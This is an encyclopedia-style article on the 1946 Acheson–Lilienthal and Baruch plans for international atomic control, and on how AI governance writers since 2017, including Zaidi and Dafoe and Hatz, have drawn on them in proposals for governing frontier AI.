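# The Baruch Plan in Proposals for International Control of Frontier AI

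## What were the 1946 plans for atomic energy, and what became of them?

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to place the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served American presidents since the First World War, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), a body of twelve states that the UN General Assembly had founded that January. He based it on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a State Department study from March 1946. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it never took effect.

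Since 2017, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have returned to these events. They write about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Developers of such systems need a great deal of compute, which means both the computing power used to train and run AI and the specialised chips that supply it. People often compare these chips to uranium, because each is a physical input that a large programme needs and few suppliers can provide. Inspectors can count chips and look for the data centres that house them, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. The comparison is weaker commercially, since uranium had little commercial use in 1946, while businesses worldwide already depend on AI chips. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*,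 Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge that the nuclear supply chain is probably easier to control without much disruption to industry.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Proposals for international control predate the first atomic bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about a post-war arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount, and by the end of 1945 groups of scientists were campaigning for international control. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly of them. In December the Soviet government agreed to a UN commission on the subject but insisted, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had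 a veto.

The American government still had no plan to put before such a commission. In January 1946 the Secretary of State gave the problem to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee handed the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was its physicist, and the other three were senior men from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. In a little over seven weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they offered as "a place to begin" and not as a finished plan.

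The consultants started, as most people who had thought about control did, from a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to check that states complied, but they unanimously rejected it. For much of the way from ore to finished product, making reactor fuel and making bombs involve the same operations in the same kinds of plant. An inspector in a lawful plant would therefore have to work out what its owner intended to do with the output. This would require a very large staff. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one plant separating uranium by diffusion. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

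They also doubted that good people would take the job. They thought pure policing would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, and an agency staffed that way would soon fall behind the science. Its inspectors would then be unable to search intelligently for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of. Worse, as long as each nation ran its own mines and reactors, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a motive to begin secret work.

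They proposed changing what the law forbade. If only an international agency may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, and nobody has to wait for proof of what the ore is for. The same holds for plutonium reactors. Inspection remained vital, but on a much smaller scale, and they expected to need systematic inspection only for raw materials. Elsewhere, the Authority's engineers would observe activities while running its own plants and advising the operators of licensed ones. If the engineers suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state concerned to let them in.

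### What the Authority would own and what states could keep

Barnard and colleagues counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 (the rarer form of uranium that can fuel a bomb), and turning that material into a weapon. Only the Authority could carry out such activities. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, and do all the mining and refining. It would build and run the separation plants and the plutonium reactors, including successors to the American works at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It alone would research atomic explosives, because an agency that knew less than a potential violator could not recognise new dangers.

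Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has a good deal of uranium. Rich deposits of either occur only under special geological conditions. The scheme therefore treated control of these two metals as enough for the next decade or two, and allowed the Authority to add others if science required it.

States and private firms could still do a wide range of atomic work. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors, and eventually operate power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. The Authority would license the reactors and lease them fuel, which it would continue to own. Making that fuel required dangerous plants, which the Authority would run and which also produced power. The report therefore estimated that about half of all atomic power would remain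 in the Authority's hands. The boundary between safe and dangerous work was expected to shift, so the Authority would have to re-examine it regularly.

Denaturing made the power stations look safe. It means mixing into the fuel an isotope, a variant of the same element with the same chemistry, that makes the material unsuitable for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot remove the isotope. The public overestimated this protection, and twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, explained its limits in a press statement of 9 April (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). A state that wanted to reverse the process would need plants like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plants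 already existed. With some materials, denaturing would weaken a bomb but not prevent one. Oppenheimer, who had worked on the March report, signed the statement, and the group still expected denaturing to help as part of the larger scheme.

### Siting and the handover

The consultants accepted that international ownership would not stop a government from sending soldiers into a plant on its own soil. The Authority could not defend its property against the host country, and a UN guard would be little more than a token. They therefore proposed spreading mines, stockpiles, separation plants and reactors among countries according to a plan in the founding charter, so that a state which seized the facilities on its territory would find its rivals holding similar ones. The aim was to ensure that a surprise seizure would gain a state little and give other countries a clear warning. The siting chapter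 of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as published by Atomic Archive, adds that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. Small stockpiles and cautious plant design would help prevent that time from shrinking.

Strategic considerations would therefore determine which countries received the dangerous plants. A host government could still choose the site within its borders, and the Authority could hand over the electricity at the plant for the government to distribute as it liked. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report openly explained why other nations needed a strategic balance. With Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos all in the United States, they had to trust American intentions or build their own plants in secret.

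Reaching that balance would take years, and the United States would make its concessions in stages. Control of raw materials would come first, since nothing else could work without it, followed by industrial production and then explosives. The United States would also share its knowledge in stages. American delegates would at first disclose only the theory that other governments needed to judge the proposals. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was created, the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped nation up to a year in a five-year bomb programme, and considered that acceptable.

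The plan required the United States to stop making atomic bombs at some stage, but Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the plan did not set the date, which a later American government would have to decide. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that American plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so the country would be well placed to rearm if the scheme collapsed. They thought the American monopoly would be gone, or nearly gone, within five to twenty years anyway.

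### What Baruch changed

President Truman asked Baruch to lead the negotiations in March 1946. Baruch first wanted to write his own plan but then adopted most of the consultants' proposals, including the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous activities and the spreading of plants around the world. He was less enthusiastic about denaturing and told the commission that the public had overestimated it. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), differs from the March report in four ways.

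Baruch's largest change was to add penalties, and the Department of Energy historians treat enforcement as his one major change. According to the same account, the consultants had not mentioned penalties because they wanted to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. They relied on clear warnings and left the response to other nations. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one. He suggested that individuals might be held personally responsible for violations, as at Nuremberg.

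Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch demanded that no state be able to veto punishment for violating the atomic treaty, and said he was raising the veto only in relation to atomic energy. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he did not think the Council could debate and reach a decision in that time.

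Baruch also proposed lighter control of private industry. The consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease all uranium and thorium and do the mining itself, but Baruch spoke of bringing the ores under its "dominion" and let the form of control vary with geology and economics. He asked for as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. The Authority would still completely manage plants making dangerous quantities of bomb material and own what they produced.

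Of the consultants' proposals, Baruch changed the order of disclosure least. He too offered the commission enough information to understand the proposals, with more to come after ratification and the rest in stages. But the consultants had left much of this timetable to negotiation, while Baruch presented it as a set of American conditions. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only when a system of control was working and the punishments were in force.

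### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty of his own, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). Its parties would renounce the use and manufacture of atomic weapons, destroy all existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass national laws to punish violators. Control measures would come only afterwards, and the veto would remain.

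The positions moved a little during the autumn. At the end of July, Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, though he accepted that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By October, a scientific adviser to his delegation was warning Moscow that it appeared to oppose all verification. On 9 November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control and special inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which is based on his papers. He had also been running a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb since August 1945.

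Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and the UNAEC voted on 30 December 1946 (the Department of Energy account gives the 31st). Kihss (1946) covered the meeting for the *New York Herald Tribune* in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko agreed that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority, but held that sanctions without a veto contradicted the Charter. Ten states voted for a report that contained Baruch's main principles: the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

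The vote only sent a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further. In the United Nations debate of February 1947, the Soviet Union called the American proposals one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly in atomic production. In March the Council asked the UNAEC for a second report. In June the Soviet Union offered a more detailed inspection proposal, under which an international commission would periodically visit atomic plants, but it did not include international ownership. The Department of Energy historians consider the Baruch Plan effectively dead by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. That year the United States proposed that the UNAEC suspend its work, and most members agreed, despite objections that the Ukrainian delegate took to the Security Council in June. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb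 on 29 August 1949.

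## How have writers on AI used the 1946 plans since 2017?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the Baruch Plan in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked what the first project to build AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks might do if it were far ahead of everyone else, and compared it to the United States between 1945 and 1949. The Americans could have threatened to bomb any country that began a nuclear programme. They could also have given up their monopoly in exchange for a United Nations that had no vetoes and was the only holder of nuclear weapons. Bostrom saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt at this bargain. In his account, Stalin refused because other states could easily outvote the Soviet bloc. Bostrom used the episode to illustrate the choices open to a country with a large lead, and did not propose it as a design for an AI agency.

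Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how the American government handled nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. Its three goals for AI policy are preserving the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites the report for the point that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail. The goal of preserving the lead is hard to reconcile with the 1946 plans, under which the United States would eventually have given up its lead.

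Zaidi and Dafoe published the main historical study in 2021, and others soon cited it, some only in passing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) lists the study in its references, but Hatz groups the paper with those that take a later body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as a model. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. According to Hatz, they conceded that states would have to give up much of their sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent, but thought that new technologies might need solutions of that scope.

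Campaigners began drafting treaties in 2023. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) is a plan to put the most advanced research inside one international body and forbid it elsewhere, a monopoly similar to that of the Atomic Development Authority. In June 2024 the activist Rufo Guerreschi called for a "Baruch Plan for AI" in his essay *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, and he now leads a coalition of that name.

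### Statements by public figures

Prominent people who compare AI with nuclear technology are often not referring to the 1946 plans. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an oversight body similar to the IAEA. At the UN Security Council in 2025, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged members to govern AI as the Council had once governed nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. The UN summary of the meeting gives no further detail about his comparison.

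Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he asks for frontier AI to be licensed in the same way as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy, report security incidents and carry liability insurance. The speech does not mention 1946, Baruch or the IAEA, though a week earlier Bengio had told the news agency AFP that the world needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). The headline of Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026) kept only the nuclear comparison.

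Licensing would leave AI development with the companies. The consultants of 1946 accepted licences only for work they considered safe. Bengio also asked for technical safety solutions backed by international agreements, but not for an international owner.

### The larger literature on the IAEA

The IAEA was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened its role. Its inspectors check nuclear material in plants owned by states and companies. The 1946 consultants had considered this arrangement and rejected it as inadequate, so a writer who proposes an "IAEA for AI" wants something close to what they turned down.

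Many more writers cite the IAEA than cite the 1946 plans. Hatz names ten works that discuss the agency as a model, while her chapter draws on three for the 1946 plans: Zaidi and Dafoe, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and a RAND Corporation study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025). Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions, based on seven kinds of model, from scientific panels to joint laboratories. They warned that proposals copying decades-old organisations often underestimate how much international politics has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules and bodies instead of creating new ones.

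The idea of an IAEA for AI predates 2023. Simon Chesterman, a professor of law in Singapore, published a case for an international AI agency in August 2021, and Hatz lists a 2019 article by Nindler among the works that discuss the IAEA as a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is therefore wrong to date the idea to mid-2023, when the Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who proposed it.

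The same paper lists three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI: states do not agree about AI's risks as they did about nuclear risks in 1957, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA itself has failed. It replies that the major states do agree frontier AI could threaten national security, and that training a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, even if the product is software. None of the three criticisms concerns international ownership or the veto, which divided the UNAEC. An argument against an IAEA for AI may therefore not apply to a 1946-style scheme, and vice versa.

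*The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, an October 2025 article by the law professors Martin and Kelly, is a clear example of writing that cites the later non-proliferation regime but does not mention the 1946 plans. Martin and Kelly want a binding convention limited to the conditions under which companies and states develop AGI. They say the model people raise most often is the non-proliferation regime, with the IAEA as inspector. But they expect controlling AGI to involve many of the same problems as controlling biological weapons, where inspectors struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. They point out that 189 states have nevertheless joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

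Some of these proposals still face Baruch's problem with enforcement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends referring serious violations to a multilateral enforcement body, much as the IAEA board can report a state to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Security Council's five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, asked what scholars gain from comparing AI with nuclear technology when the two differ so much. She searched Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". She scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She selected 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance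 and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

She sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security and strategy
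- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

The 1946 plans appear mainly in the first of these areas. They also appear under security and strategy, where Boudreaux and colleagues contrast Baruch's failure with the relative success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hatz, earlier studies often looked at the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to draw on the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control.

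Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that software is hard to detect and that AI changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that most of the criticism assumes writers want to copy a nuclear policy, which requires the two technologies to be alike. She found them instead borrowing concepts, drawing warnings and opening radical options to discussion, which in her view requires only some common ground.

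### Do these uses survive the differences?

Her argument holds for concepts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) combined a model of arms races with features of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Readers can check the assumptions in both cases against what they know about AI, regardless of the ideas' nuclear origin.

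Warnings are more difficult. Hatz writes that their insight comes from the differences between the technologies. This is true when a policy worked for nuclear technology because of something AI lacks. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, for example, but nobody can measure copied software in the same way. But Hatz also gives the failure of the Baruch Plan as an example, and that warning relies on similarity, so each difference between 1946 and the present weakens it. A similar plan for AI would fail for the same reason only if the cause were present again. If Soviet leaders refused because the terms favoured the United States, the warning applies to any AI treaty that favours one country. If Stalin was set on having his own bomb and would have refused any terms, the failure shows little about the terms.

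Citing the Baruch Plan to make radical options discussable requires the least similarity between 1946 and today, since it is enough that a government once made such an offer. This use also establishes the least. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on precedents for each article, cautions that a precedent shows a plan can be carried out, not that it will work. Nobody carried out the Baruch Plan, so it shows only that a great power can propose such a plan. Even that proposal came soon after Hiroshima, and several works in the review observe that no comparable event has united governments over AI.

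Hatz's selection criteria also limit the finding, because they would have excluded an author who called the comparison worthless without working through a nuclear case. The review therefore shows how people who find nuclear history useful apply it. It does not test whether their conclusions about AI were right.

### Four uses of the 1946 plans

Hatz's functions cover nuclear history in general. Writers who cite the 1946 plans in particular use them in four ways.

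Some writers use the 1946 plans as a blueprint. Guerreschi wants a treaty between the United States and China inspired by the Baruch Plan, and his coalition is trying to persuade people close to President Trump to back it. Commentators have also compared other people's proposals to the plans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several proposals for an international AI monopoly as following the lines of the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans. One is Miles Brundage's, which he named after CERN, the European physics laboratory.

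Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) uses the 1946 plan as proof that bold offers were once official policy. Written for readers who have never heard the story, it opens with a government that is a few years ahead of its rivals, hears from scientists that a new technology threatens humanity, and offers to place the technology under international authority. It then reveals that these events happened in 1946 and are not a hypothetical about pausing AI. The essay makes a pause look less far-fetched, though in the same passage the main rival rejects the offer for fear of losing its own chance at the technology.

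Boudreaux and colleagues treat the Baruch Plan as a warning about how to design an AI agreement. In Hatz's summary, they conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. On this reading, a plan with different terms might succeed.

Some writers treat the failure of international atomic control as a reason to doubt similar proposals for AI. Rendall and colleagues write that proposals for an AI monopoly, or for an international agency to regulate superintelligence, face some of the obstacles that have long held back international control of atomic energy. They do not call such proposals hopeless, but they have more faith in joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even if the other initiatives fail. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon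 Sovereigns*, reaches a similar judgement without naming the Baruch Plan. Reviewing a history by Zaidi, he notes that campaigners tried and failed to place both aviation and atomic energy under bodies run by several states. Although he argued for an AI agency in 2021, he now sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency.

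The alternative that Rendall and colleagues prefer also has a nuclear precedent. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. But Ding (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, found that passing on information was not enough for the more complex nuclear safety technologies. The two sides had to work closely together, which required a high degree of trust because each risked exposing sensitive information to the other.

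## What lessons did the main historical study written for AI governance draw?

Much of the AI governance literature on 1946 relies on one working paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Waqar Zaidi, a historian at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, wrote it with Allan Dafoe for the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which published it in March 2021. They asked whether powerful people would put aside narrow interests when a technology threatened everyone. They review the years 1944 to 1951, but most of their evidence on international control comes from 1945 and 1946.

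The study draws mainly on other historians' books, with some official documents. It recommends Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* as the most detailed and reliable account and cites it throughout the notes, so its account of American policy depends largely on Herken's.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore rely less on the outcome than on moments within the episode, which they study to see how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. This gives them more observations, but the observations are not independent because the same few Americans appear in most of them.

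The study also concentrates on the United States, because there was less historical work to draw on for the Soviet Union. Its lessons on public opinion and domestic politics are therefore almost entirely about a democracy, and are much less help in judging how a proposal for AI would fare inside an authoritarian government.

### Radical plans and half-hearted supporters

Governments can adopt proposals that would normally look naive. Zaidi and Dafoe think this is more likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946. Many people expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future major war, and World War II had convinced many that ordinary politics had failed. The founding of the United Nations made more new institutions seem possible, and scientists who had helped build the bomb were campaigning for international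 control.

The supporters did not all want the same thing, and some kept changing their minds. In December 1944, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise at home in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped that demand and was proposing a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, while the United States and Britain would share peaceful uses and agree not to use the bomb. He presented the idea to the cabinet just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates look for officials who are about to leave office, since they can back an idealistic policy at little personal risk.

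Other supporters had more cynical motives. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Some officials hoped that negotiations would please the public and that the Soviet Union would get the blame if the talks failed. Baruch and his team believed they were offering the most the United States could safely give. They preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the country to dominate atomic weapons for decades.

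Such people were a minority among the plan's elite supporters, but they held high positions and their backing counted for more. Their backing also disappeared quickly. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer, who had helped design the plan, was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that advocates need a broad coalition. Byrnes's first attempts in late 1945 failed because he had shut out powerful sceptics in Congress, who then undermined him. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report did better because its sponsors had the support of much of the State Department, New Deal liberals and the scientists' movement.

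### Secrecy and public opinion

Secrecy delayed serious thought about control. Few people knew about the bomb until August 1945, and those who did were busy with the end of the war and the postwar settlement. Stimson set out the problem clearly in April 1945, but Zaidi and Dafoe find little serious work on international control in the months that followed.

Secrecy also gave power to whoever controlled the information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said from November 1945 onwards that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949. He was counting on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so his listeners could not check his reasoning. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard had expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but secrecy rules had kept them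 from pressing the point.

Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. In January 1946, American planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

International control lost much of its public support when news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Groves may have been the source of the stories. They do not think secrecy always harms cooperation. In a note, they mention that it can protect conciliatory gestures that a hawkish public would punish, such as Nixon's opening to China.

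The polls cited in the study show that the public held conflicting and often mistaken beliefs. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In October 1947, about 60 per cent believed that the Soviet Union was already making bombs in quantity. Groves, the best-informed expert, was about as wrong in the opposite direction, expecting a Soviet bomb much later than it came.

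Public opinion still influenced policy. Domestic pressure pushed Truman into endorsing international control before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. Zaidi and Dafoe advise advocates to run publicity campaigns, but by their own account, Baruch stressed the veto so heavily to the American public that he left himself little room to compromise on it. Critics such as Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could act against it anyway, even by going to war.

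### Experts, technical bets and domestic politics

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report depended on a physicist, Oppenheimer, who taught the rest of the group how atomic energy worked and then drafted much of the text. Scientists also predicted the date of the Soviet bomb more accurately than Groves did.

The experts relied on denaturing reactor fuel to keep national power stations safe. Zaidi and Dafoe call this fix highly speculative and think the planners could plausibly have foreseen that it would disappoint.

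Many scientists were also poor politicians. After meeting some of them in August 1946, the diplomat George Kennan reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". The scientists had no effective answer to the spy scandal or to Baruch's appointment. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts may achieve more by shaping political discussion than by doing a little more technical work.

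The American government's atomic policymaking was confused and often driven by domestic concerns. For much of 1946, Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. That fight took up time that scientists might have spent examining the international plan. Republicans and conservatives sided with the military on domestic control, and the alliance drew them towards the military's opposition to international control as well.

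Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, and soon regretted it. Baruch wrote his own plan partly out of vanity, because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

### The risks of cooperation and the appeal of force

Negotiating can do harm even if nobody signs anything. American officials risked giving away technical knowledge or revealing how few bombs they had. They could also offend allies, as Byrnes did when he bargained directly with Moscow in December 1945 and left out the French.

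The Soviet Union faced a different danger, because inspectors could locate its atomic plants, making them easier to bomb. A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any control body to be American in practice. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could keep making bombs during most of the transition.

Zaidi and Dafoe list nine lessons in their introduction and add another at the end of the main text, that even preventive war can gain advocates. Several American generals favoured it, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell for a time. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States.

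Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no attack came. The American public was tired of war, and the Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe. American planners did not know where to aim, and they had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Overconfidence may also have helped, since officials who expected a long atomic monopoly saw less need to strike.

That last reason complicates the advice on secrecy. Better information about the Soviet programme would have strengthened the argument for a treaty by showing that the monopoly would be short, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it could also have triggered a war.

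### Why supporters and opponents can both quote the study

Supporters and opponents of internationalizing AI can both cite Zaidi and Dafoe accurately. Supporters can quote their remark that it is amazing how far the debate got in 1946, and can note that hard-headed officials backed the plan. Opponents can reply that these officials abandoned it within months, and that Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the talks.

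Both sides can also use the lessons because of their wording. Many are claims about what "may" or "can" happen, which few events could contradict. For example, the lesson that a radical proposal may gain support in the right circumstances would hold even if those circumstances almost never arose. Zaidi and Dafoe offer the history only as a source of inspiration and insight, and caution that no episode is a clean analogy for AI.

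The study has also reached non-specialists. The *Financial Times* discussed Zaidi and Dafoe's paper in an opinion piece, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract in April 2023 under the title *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*. BlueDot, a training organisation, reprints the lesson on radical proposals in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

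Popular accounts of 1946 tend to draw simpler lessons. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and wants AI agreements that make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei concludes that agreements are hard, especially with dictatorships, and that limited enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe also doubt that Stalin would have agreed, but much of the confusion they describe arose in Washington.

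### Zaidi's history of aviation and atomic energy

Zaidi's book came out in May 2021, two months after the study. It grew out of his doctoral thesis and is about "technological internationalism", a belief that powerful machines and the experts who understood them could be used to build a peaceful world order. Chesterman notes in his review that the book mentions AI in one sentence on the last page.

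This belief predated the atomic bomb. In a short essay on the book *Technological Internationalism*, Zaidi (2021) describes proposals from around the time of the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference. States would have handed their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, and kept only light aircraft. The League would have run an air force and an airline. The consultants of 1946 divided atomic work in much the same way.

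This history qualifies the lesson about radical proposals. Hiroshima made international control urgent, but internationalists had been promoting similar schemes for two decades and only had to apply them to a new technology. The history also conflicts with Zaidi and Dafoe's statement that no other armaments attracted such proposals in the 1940s. According to Chesterman, the Soviet delegation itself raised the idea of an international air force at the 1944 talks that planned the UN.

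The campaign for international control of aviation also failed. It adds less evidence than an independent case would, because many of the same ideas and movements lay behind both campaigns.

In the book chapter *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (2021), Zaidi treats the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch Plans as two of several competing schemes. The World Federalists, the Carnegie Endowment and others had their own, and each group was defending its view of world order as well as responding to the bomb. In *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021), Zaidi finds that long-established internationalist societies did more to spread such proposals in Britain than the scientists' associations did. The main study's lesson about the influence of technical experts may therefore apply mainly to the United States.

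In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi is also more sceptical about the experts' motives, arguing that internationalists, including atomic scientists, promoted themselves as the people with scientific solutions. Many of them expected an international police force to impose peace with bombers and, after 1945, with atomic bombs. International control and the threat of force were therefore closer than they appear in the study's list of lessons.

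Zaidi opens his book with a change of heart by David Lilienthal, who had chaired the consultants in 1946. In lectures at Princeton in 1963, soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Lilienthal said that he and others had been under an illusion. The bomb seemed so revolutionary that they assumed the remedy must be equally sweeping, and they became obsessed with finding a "Grand Solution". Zaidi replies that the proposals were more varied than Lilienthal remembered, but the criticism still bears directly on his study with Dafoe. They treat the shock of a new technology as an opportunity because it makes radical policies feasible, whereas Lilienthal thought that this shock had led him to the wrong policy.

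### Other histories for readers interested in AI

Some later writers compare AI with more than one technology. RAND, an American research organisation, examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Using four cases reduces dependence on any single one, although readers must still decide which technology AI most resembles. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) thinks analysts pay too much attention to nuclear weapons. She expects AGI to follow the path of other information technologies, and recommends studying how states managed or failed to control those.

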